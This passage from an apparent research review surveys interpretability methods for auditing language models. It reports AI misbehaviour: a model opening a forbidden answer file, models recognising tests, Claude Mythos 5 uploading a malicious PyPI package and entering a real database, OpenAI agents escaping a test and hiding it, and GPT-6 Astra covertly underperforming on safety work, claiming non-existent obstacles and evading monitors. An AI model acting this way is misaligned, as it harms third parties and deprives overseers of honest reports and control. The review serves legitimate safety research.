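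For their main detector, Al Zami and colleagues added this score to one from the deceptive characters. The detector ranked lies better than an ordinary probe at the same layer on all four models, although both were near chance on Qwen. It would have placed 16th of 30 in an outside competition. In that competition's track for methods with access to internals, the winning entry scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors Al Zami and colleagues tried caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

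On Liars' Bench, a language model that reads only the transcript was the strongest detector overall, but it failed on lies about knowledge, where the transcript contains no clue. Al Zami and colleagues describe a June 2026 study in which Cooney and colleagues checked that their lying models really held the beliefs they denied. With that check in place, detectors that read activations did much worse, while a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got their best results from training models on general examples of honesty and from prompts that encourage honesty. Probes are therefore most clearly useful when the reasoning is hidden or omits the lie, but researchers also have the fewest reliable labels for those cases.

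### Whether finer units do better

The evidence that finer units would fix a coarse detector is weak. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features did not beat plain probes at recognising harmful requests, which are easier to label than deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, also from 2025, features whose labels mention deception were mostly inactive while models lied strategically.

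The two failures probably have different causes. In DeepMind's comparison nobody had to name a feature, so bad labels can't be to blame. If $\hat{x}$ is the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation $x$, then a probe's reading splits into

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

A linear classifier on the features can reproduce the first term exactly if each feature's weight is the dot product of $w$ and that feature's direction. It can't use the second term, the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed, whereas a probe trained directly on the activations can use both. This limitation comes from the features themselves, or at least from how incompletely current dictionaries cover the activations.

 

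The labels are the more likely cause of the *Secret Agenda* result. A feature that responds to stories about liars will be labelled "deception", but it may not respond when the model itself lies. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire paper by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports a similar mismatch for sycophancy. Steering along one direction made a model more sycophantic, but when a language model looked at the tokens that scored highest along it, it mostly described them as formatting and sentence boundaries, much as it did for a random direction. Anyone judging the direction by those descriptions would have discarded it.

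Named features did help in another of Fel and colleagues' experiments. A classifier for collapsed lungs had learned to look for chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. An AI agent read descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's features and picked out suspicious ones, including those for drains, heart-monitor leads and text printed on the X-ray. With the best settings, training the classifier not to rely on these features raised its accuracy on the group of patients where it did worst from 33% to at least 56%, the accuracy achieved with balanced training data. Features seem more useful for discovering what to measure than for measuring it, though this evidence comes from images.

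### One thing or many

If every lie passed through a shared mechanism, one direction could be enough to detect them all, given good training data. The most striking evidence comes from *Rift* (2026), in which a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000. The result held when the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length as the prompts that asked for lies. Probes also transferred between model families. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe, which transferred from chemical symbols to astrologers, also supports the idea of a shared mechanism. But both studies used prompts that set the model up to say something false, so the lies might share little more than a conflict between a statement and a well-known fact.

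Other findings are consistent with "deception" being a name for several related mechanisms. Natarajan and colleagues, cited in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), found that different types of deception can have different representations, although some overlap heavily. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail to generalize from one type of lie to another, especially when the transcript doesn't reveal the lie.

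Smith and colleagues point out that a regular pattern of behaviour needn't have a regular internal cause. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, where one piece moves aside to reveal a threat from another, without containing anything that represents a discovered attack, because it finds these moves by searching for good ones. They expect simple, reflex-like deception to rely on separate mechanisms. The one element they see as shared in present models' strategic deception is that the models have to write out their plan. This is also the element most likely to disappear as models become able to do more without writing.

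The evidence so far favours a position between the two readings. Models do seem to have a fairly general signal for stating something false about the world, and a coarse probe can read it once the training data separate truth from obedience to instructions. Lies about the model's own knowledge and many spontaneous lies don't reliably show up in that signal. This agrees with Cammarata's expectation of finer structure beneath the word "deception", but it doesn't mean that an auditor needs every feature. A handful of directions, each for a known kind of lie, might be enough for most cases, though nobody can train a direction for a kind of lie they haven't thought of.

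### When lies are rare

Even a very good detector runs into difficulty when most answers are honest. Suppose that it catches 95% of lies, gives a false alarm on 1% of honest answers, and monitors a model that lies once in 10,000 answers. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx \frac{1}{106}$$

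In 10,000 answers, there is on average one lie, and the detector raises about 100 false alarms. On a benchmark where half the answers are lies, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right, so benchmark results make its alarms look more reliable than they are when lies are rare. If the detector caught only 47% of lies, the best rate Al Zami and colleagues measured, about 1 in 214 of its alarms on the 10,000 answers would be right.

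Whether one correct alarm in 106 is good enough depends on how the alarms are used. Someone searching for lies would have to read, on average, 106 transcripts to find one instead of 10,000. But a system that blocked every flagged answer would be intolerable, because it would block 105 honest answers for each lie. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

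A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 47% of the answers that both flagged would be lies. But detectors tend to share their mistakes. One of Al Zami and colleagues' directions flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", whether true or false, and a second probe that did the same would only repeat those false alarms.

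Counting alarms doesn't show whether a model ever lies, either. The detector would flag 1.0094% of this model's answers and 1% of a perfectly honest model's. An auditor would need around 18 million answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Probes as a training signal

Developers can also use a probe during training, to reward a model for doing a task in the right way. This training can weaken the probe, so that a low score no longer means the behaviour is gone, and many safety researchers therefore consider the practice taboo. The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* repeats the warning and doubts whether Goodfire's approach avoids the problem, while *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that it would be a mistake not to find out. Goodfire had earlier used probes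 as rewards to cut hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B by 58%.

Fel and colleagues' paper, from November 2026, measures both the behaviour and the detector. In one experiment they trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles, with the answer in a file that the model had orders not to open. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which it opened the file went from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted from each attempt's reward a multiple of its score along a direction for cheating:

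$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Here $s$ compares the attempt's highest score with those of other attempts at the same puzzle. Cheating nearly vanished, and the model honestly solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles. The simpler remedy of discarding attempts that cheated worked in only one of three runs. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model had never trained on. On those puzzles, the model from ordinary training opened a forbidden solution file 99% of the time, while the models trained with the penalty did so at most 0.4% of the time.

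The original probe's accuracy after training depended on the form of the penalty. Before training, its balanced accuracy was 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. When the penalty affected only which attempts earned a reward, accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. When training could also adjust the activations that the probe reads, accuracy fell to 0.57, although the model cheated just as rarely. A new probe fitted to the trained model reached at least 0.97 in every case. The researchers ran these checks on transcripts from the original model, so the results show that the trained model still represents cheating when it reads about it, but not that a probe would catch the trained model's own rare attempts.

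The same pattern appeared with harmful answers. A reward based on a frozen copy of the model cut a harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01 in two models, while the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to about 0.84. As a side effect, the models refused 14 to 20% of safe requests. Penalising the model's reliance on the sycophancy direction kept sycophancy from growing during a stage of training that normally increases it. Fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic, so filtering them out would have removed almost nothing.

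None of these experiments trained against deception, and the models were small, roughly 1/300th the size of the leading systems according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Refitting a probe also takes new labelled examples. These are easy to get for the number puzzles, because a log shows whether the model opened the file. No log shows whether a model intends to mislead, so a developer who trained against a deception probe might not be able to repair it reliably afterwards.

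## Audits of released models and investigations of incidents

People who audit a model before release, or investigate it after an incident, have no answer key to check their findings against, so they can only compare one kind of evidence with another. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave fairly detailed accounts of such work, including the kinds of description their investigators used.

### Turning an activation into text and back

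Anthropic's audits before release now use natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. They make two copies of the model under study and train them together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimises the squared error, and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

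$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $R(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Plain copies of the model write nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text behind each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variance, and as with a sparse autoencoder, an auditor can't tell whether the missing part matters.

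The readout is coarse, but unlike a probe, it doesn't require the auditor to choose a question beforehand. However, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about five million tokens, and the researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical.

In one case, such descriptions helped to explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript the reply was in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the switch. Four other transcripts, each with a different language, showed the same pattern. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and then found such examples in the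 data.

The descriptions never stated this cause. People worked it out, starting from a concept in the descriptions that didn't belong in an English conversation, which is the kind of clue these tools are good at finding. This fits the results of a test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, in which the same type of tool almost never connected a prompt's features with the behaviour they caused.

In another case, finer detail helped to check a hypothesis. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The team tested this by tracing which sparse-autoencoder features had influenced the reply. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the calculator ran, and it outweighed a feature for numbers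 ending in 92. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

### Checking the descriptions for errors

The verbalizer often makes things up. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Training rewards good reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truth. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

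Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that distinguish true claims from false ones. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so reconstruction quality is a poor test of any single claim.

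The two copies could also have developed a private code that carries information in odd wordings. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The tests for false claims all concern the model's input text, which anyone can look up. An auditor wants to know about the model's internal reasoning, and nobody has shown that the same signs of reliability apply there. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could also infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

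Editing a description gives a more direct test. If $z'$ is the edited version and $\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$, the researchers change the model's own activation to

$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. They tried this on a prompt that asked for a random odd number, although the model's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference at a single token, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the thing to write, so the description seems to have captured a belief that influenced the choice. The original behaviour was brittle, however, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A similar edit,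 from a rabbit to a mouse in a half-finished rhyme, worked only about half the time.

### Knowing about a test without mentioning it

The main safety use of these descriptions so far is to detect evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test could behave differently with real users, and its reasoning won't reveal this if it doesn't mention the test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him, and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

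To measure how common this awareness is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model grade the descriptions. They counted a response as aware if at least one description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The model mentioned a test in more than 5% of responses only in the blackmail scenario.

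The 5% threshold comes from a comparison with ordinary work. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the grader flagged two, both about designing evaluations. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. A response also counts as flagged if the description of any one of 50 tokens is flagged, which magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag 4.9% of responses that showed no awareness.

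The same procedure can also miss awareness. If only 1% of a response's tokens show it, a sample of fifty random tokens will miss it with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. This probably explains why the measured rate of awareness in the blackmail scenario was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test.

The measure is more convincing for comparisons. Steering the model towards believing it was being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations the team tried, and steering the other way lowered it. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same in every one, although several differences were within the noise. An auditor could therefore use the tool to find which of two tests looks more artificial to a model, but not to measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

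Nine of the 16 evaluations measured ability, not alignment. Some descriptions named a well-known programming benchmark, and a model can recognise a benchmark from its format without behaving differently. To show that awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to alter the awareness and see whether the behaviour changes.

### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reused the hidden goal from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. Their version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had been trained on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal why it was doing so. AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known errors in reward models.

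Agents that could talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations succeeded in some runs without access to its training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found a description of this as a known reward-model bias. Descriptions also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

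This is good evidence that a coarse readout can be better than a list of features for naming a hidden goal. The scoring may have favoured the readout, though, because the researchers extended an earlier grading rule to credit evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rule undervalued. The tool also helped only with the underlying goal and didn't significantly increase the number of biases that agents found.

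The results also depended on which layer the researchers read activations from. Feature descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but those from autoencoders trained two thirds of the way through named only individual biases. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search only the early training data, where the invented documents were, they found the answer almost at once and the descriptions gave no benefit.

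### The words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) proposes that language models keep a small set of representations that they can report and reason with, and do most of their processing outside it. The researchers compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They compare only function and take no position on whether models have experiences.

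They find these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For layer $\ell$, the researchers compute

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial y_u}{\partial h_s} \text{ over prompts and tokens } s \le u$$

Here $h_s$ is the residual-stream vector at token $s$ in layer $\ell$, and $y_u$ is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The average is over all such pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, each $J_\ell$ would be a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

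To read an activation $h$ from layer $\ell$, they multiply it by that layer's table and apply the model's usual last step, which turns a vector into a probability for each word in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens. It treats every layer as representing words in the same way, and it tends to produce gibberish when applied to earlier layers.

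Averaging over many prompts is the important step. For example, a direction that means "give the capital of the country just mentioned" would make "Paris" more likely after a sentence about France and "Rome" more likely after one about Italy, so its average effect on any single word would be small. A direction for Paris itself would make "Paris" more likely in many contexts, so its effect would remain after averaging.

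When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which appeared in the output.

### Whether the J-space is a module

Each word in the vocabulary has its own lens direction $j_v$. The J-space is the set of activations that one can build from a few of them:

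$$h = \sum_v a_v\, j_v, \qquad a_v \ge 0, \quad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_v \text{ above zero}$$

There are more words than dimensions, so the directions overlap, as the features of the pentagon do. Together they may span the entire residual stream, so the J-space is not a block that someone could cut out of the network. Its extent also depends on $k$, which the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary.

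The J-space does seem to have a distinct function. When it was suppressed, a model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. That contrast alone could mean that any damage affects difficult tasks first. A training experiment supports the researchers' reading more directly. If a model thinks with the representations it would use to speak, changing what it would say should change what it thinks. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and ablating those representations undid most of the improvement.

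A description that correctly predicts the effects of both new training and ablation has passed a demanding test of faithfulness. This is probably the best evidence so far of a coarse functional division in a deployed model. But the division is between kinds of representation, not parts of the network. In one respect the J-space is the opposite of a module, because the lens directions interact with more of the model's weights than other directions do, in both the layers that write to the residual stream and those that read from it.

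It is more like the interfaces that Ruthenis hoped to decode, since many circuits apparently use it as a shared format. Ruthenis expected specialised parts on either side of an interface, such as a planner and a world model. The Anthropic researchers found evidence of a shared format but no clearly separable processors of that kind.

### What the lens found in audits

In alignment tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens when the model's output contained nothing of the sort. The researchers also applied the lens to two models with planted flaws. It showed "reward" and "bias" in the one that exploited errors in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in the one inclined to write malicious code. When a model read search results that contained hidden instructions, the lens showed that the model had detected the attack.

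The most important result for auditors is that the model's good behaviour sometimes depended partly on evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognised the situation wasn't real. In some tests the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers ablated those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously when it had not done so before. In those cases, an auditor who looked only at the original answers would have judged the model too favourably. It is less clear how often real users would see such behaviour, because a model that can no longer represent a scenario as fictional is in an unusual state.

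Auditors can use the lens to find a suspicious concept, but not finding one is weak evidence that none is there. Apart from some extensions to longer phrases, the lens covers only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just show the next word. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. An automatic behavior that doesn't involve the kind of reasoning that uses these representations might never appear in the lens's readings.

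Verbalizers may have a similar limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) might be unable to describe the trigger even if a mechanistic method could detect it.

### Claude on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database.

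The main question was whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. The model often wrote that it was, and Anthropic largely accepted this in its first report, in July. The September assessment withdrew that conclusion and drew on four kinds of evidence: the model's written reasoning, its answers to follow-up questions, reruns of edited transcripts, and readings of its activations.

To read the models' activations, investigators used natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. They took a result seriously when both tools indicated the same concept. The readings "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it claimed to be, or that its statements didn't match its internal state. In another incident, they weakly suggested that an unreleased research model had rationalised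 the evidence so it could continue its task.

The other methods gave more definite results. Investigators showed the outputs of Mythos 5's tools, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The model could therefore judge evidence that the systems were real correctly, but during the incident it had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

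In reruns, the model's stated doubts had little effect on its actions. Investigators inserted signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the upload. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. A perfect detector for "this may be real" would therefore have given a high reading both in runs where the model stopped and in many where it carried on. Only a plain statement that the host was on the live internet reduced uploads by the original route to zero, and the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

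The model seems to have gone outside the exercise partly because it tended to continue what it was already doing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. Investigators identified this likely cause by changing the transcript, without locating any mechanism inside the model.

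Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them, and is less certain about reruns and activation readings. That ranking is a little uncomfortable because the error in the July report came from believing what the model wrote. Follow-up answers also depended on the audience, with Mythos 5 admitting possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies and 27% of replies when investigators described the question as a private note. In a later check, monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning persuaded them that everything was simulated. An independent reading of activations would be most valuable in such a case, even if current tools can provide only weak evidence.

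Anthropic had less success looking for a cause in training and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but didn't become more frequent as that training continued. More alignment exercises during training reduced it. The evaluation organisation METR agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

An early search for similar incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access. It found no other case as serious. The search was impressive, but it covered only the models' behavior in those transcripts, so it doesn't show what they would do elsewhere.

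Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test in July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic based one of its new tests partly on that attack. In another, which recreated the PyPI situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test, so the rates are hard to apply to real systems.

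### Work that a model quietly leaves undone

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, staff first noticed on 20 August that the model was abandoning working solutions and claiming obstacles that didn't exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

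OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the other. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

The researchers then removed attempts in which Astra's reasoning showed certain signs:

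| Attempts in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt is therefore correlated with poor work, even when the reasoning contains no decision to do less. Doubt may not cause the poor work, because something else about those attempts could cause both. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits OpenAI's simplest explanation, that Astra is too cautious.

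OpenAI then examined training and found that the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one automatic grader scored covert underperformance higher than either an open refusal or complete work, but OpenAI couldn't establish that the grader caused the behaviour. A set of examples from another stage of training made models more likely to invent restrictions, but those examples alone didn't explain the behaviour either.

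OpenAI also tried changing the finished model's weights. If $\theta$ stands for Astra's weights, and $\theta_{\text{before}}$ and $\theta_{\text{after}}$ for a model's weights before and after training on those examples, the change amounts to

$$\theta' = \theta - (\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

The gap disappeared, and Astra completed more of the safety tasks. Subtracting the change is about as coarse as an intervention on a model's internals can be, because it doesn't target any particular part or feature. The result shows that one can remove a behaviour without understanding it. It doesn't identify the cause, since subtracting a change can counteract a behaviour that the change didn't cause, and OpenAI drew no firm conclusion from it.

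Outside readers disagreed about the model's motive. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who saw the report as a sign that developers don't know what is going on inside their models. An OpenAI employee known as roon thought the model was merely uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break rules. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would say that it didn't want to help. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, suspected that safety research resembles requests that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse openly.

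OpenAI found no sign in the model's reasoning that it was strategically obstructing safety research, but couldn't rule out motives that the reasoning didn't express. Reading the model's activations might help distinguish discomfort from an intention to conceal. The paired tasks would be a good test of a tool for this, because both versions have the same technical content, so any difference in the readings must come from the framing or the model's response to it.

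### Less reasoning in view

Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less informative. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model sometimes succeeded, and OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher there, said that the company's strategy had "no good substitute" for written reasoning, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Astra also mentioned being in a test much more often than Sol did. Apollo Research, which had early access, concluded that this reduced the value of its tests.

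Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads the model's text therefore has less of its reasoning to check, though this doesn't mean that the model conceals anything.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction. The team's main aim used to be to break a model down completely into understandable components and explain how they interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of incidents. It also studies models at different levels of abstraction instead of always starting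 from the smallest units.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse engineering to specific safety problems on which they can measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the example of evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where Anthropic's researchers had found simple steering more effective than more complex methods.

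Disappointment with detailed maps also helped change researchers' attitudes. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. One that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no clear connection to religion. Researchers stopped expecting one technique to explain everything.

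The tools that replaced complete maps are mostly readouts and interventions, which auditors can use without knowing how a model divides into parts, so adopting them is not a move towards module descriptions. Deadlines also influenced the laboratories' choices. A team that has to assess a model before release may reasonably prefer a fallible answer now to a complete explanation in ten years, even if it thinks only the complete explanation could rule out a hidden goal.

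### The case for continuing to take models apart

According to Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, a guide to that line of research, a complete account of a model's algorithm could let someone predict its behaviour in untested situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. The guide classifies this research as work for the worst case, where a model may be actively misleading its auditors. A readout is weakest there, because success on ordinary models doesn't show that it will work on one that hides its aims.

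The change in priorities also came before some of the more encouraging results on neurons. If Cammarata is right that networks were never as tangled as researchers believed, the disappointing maps described an approximation of the network, and studying its neurons directly could make a complete account easier to produce.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons are useful for safety work. Each neuron in the models tested adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, so it can serve as a detector and a steering direction without extra training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

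Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights. This method needs the original model, as do many of the methods in the auditing games. They labelled each neuron's function partly from its Jacobian-lens readings, so they used a coarse tool to describe fine-grained units.

Their clearest argument for detail comes from public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it. The more general methods seemed to work like a backdoor, with a mechanism that lowers the model's accuracy while the facts remain in the weights. A model can score low on a test of that knowledge whether the knowledge is hidden or erased, and examining the neurons helped them tell the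 difference.
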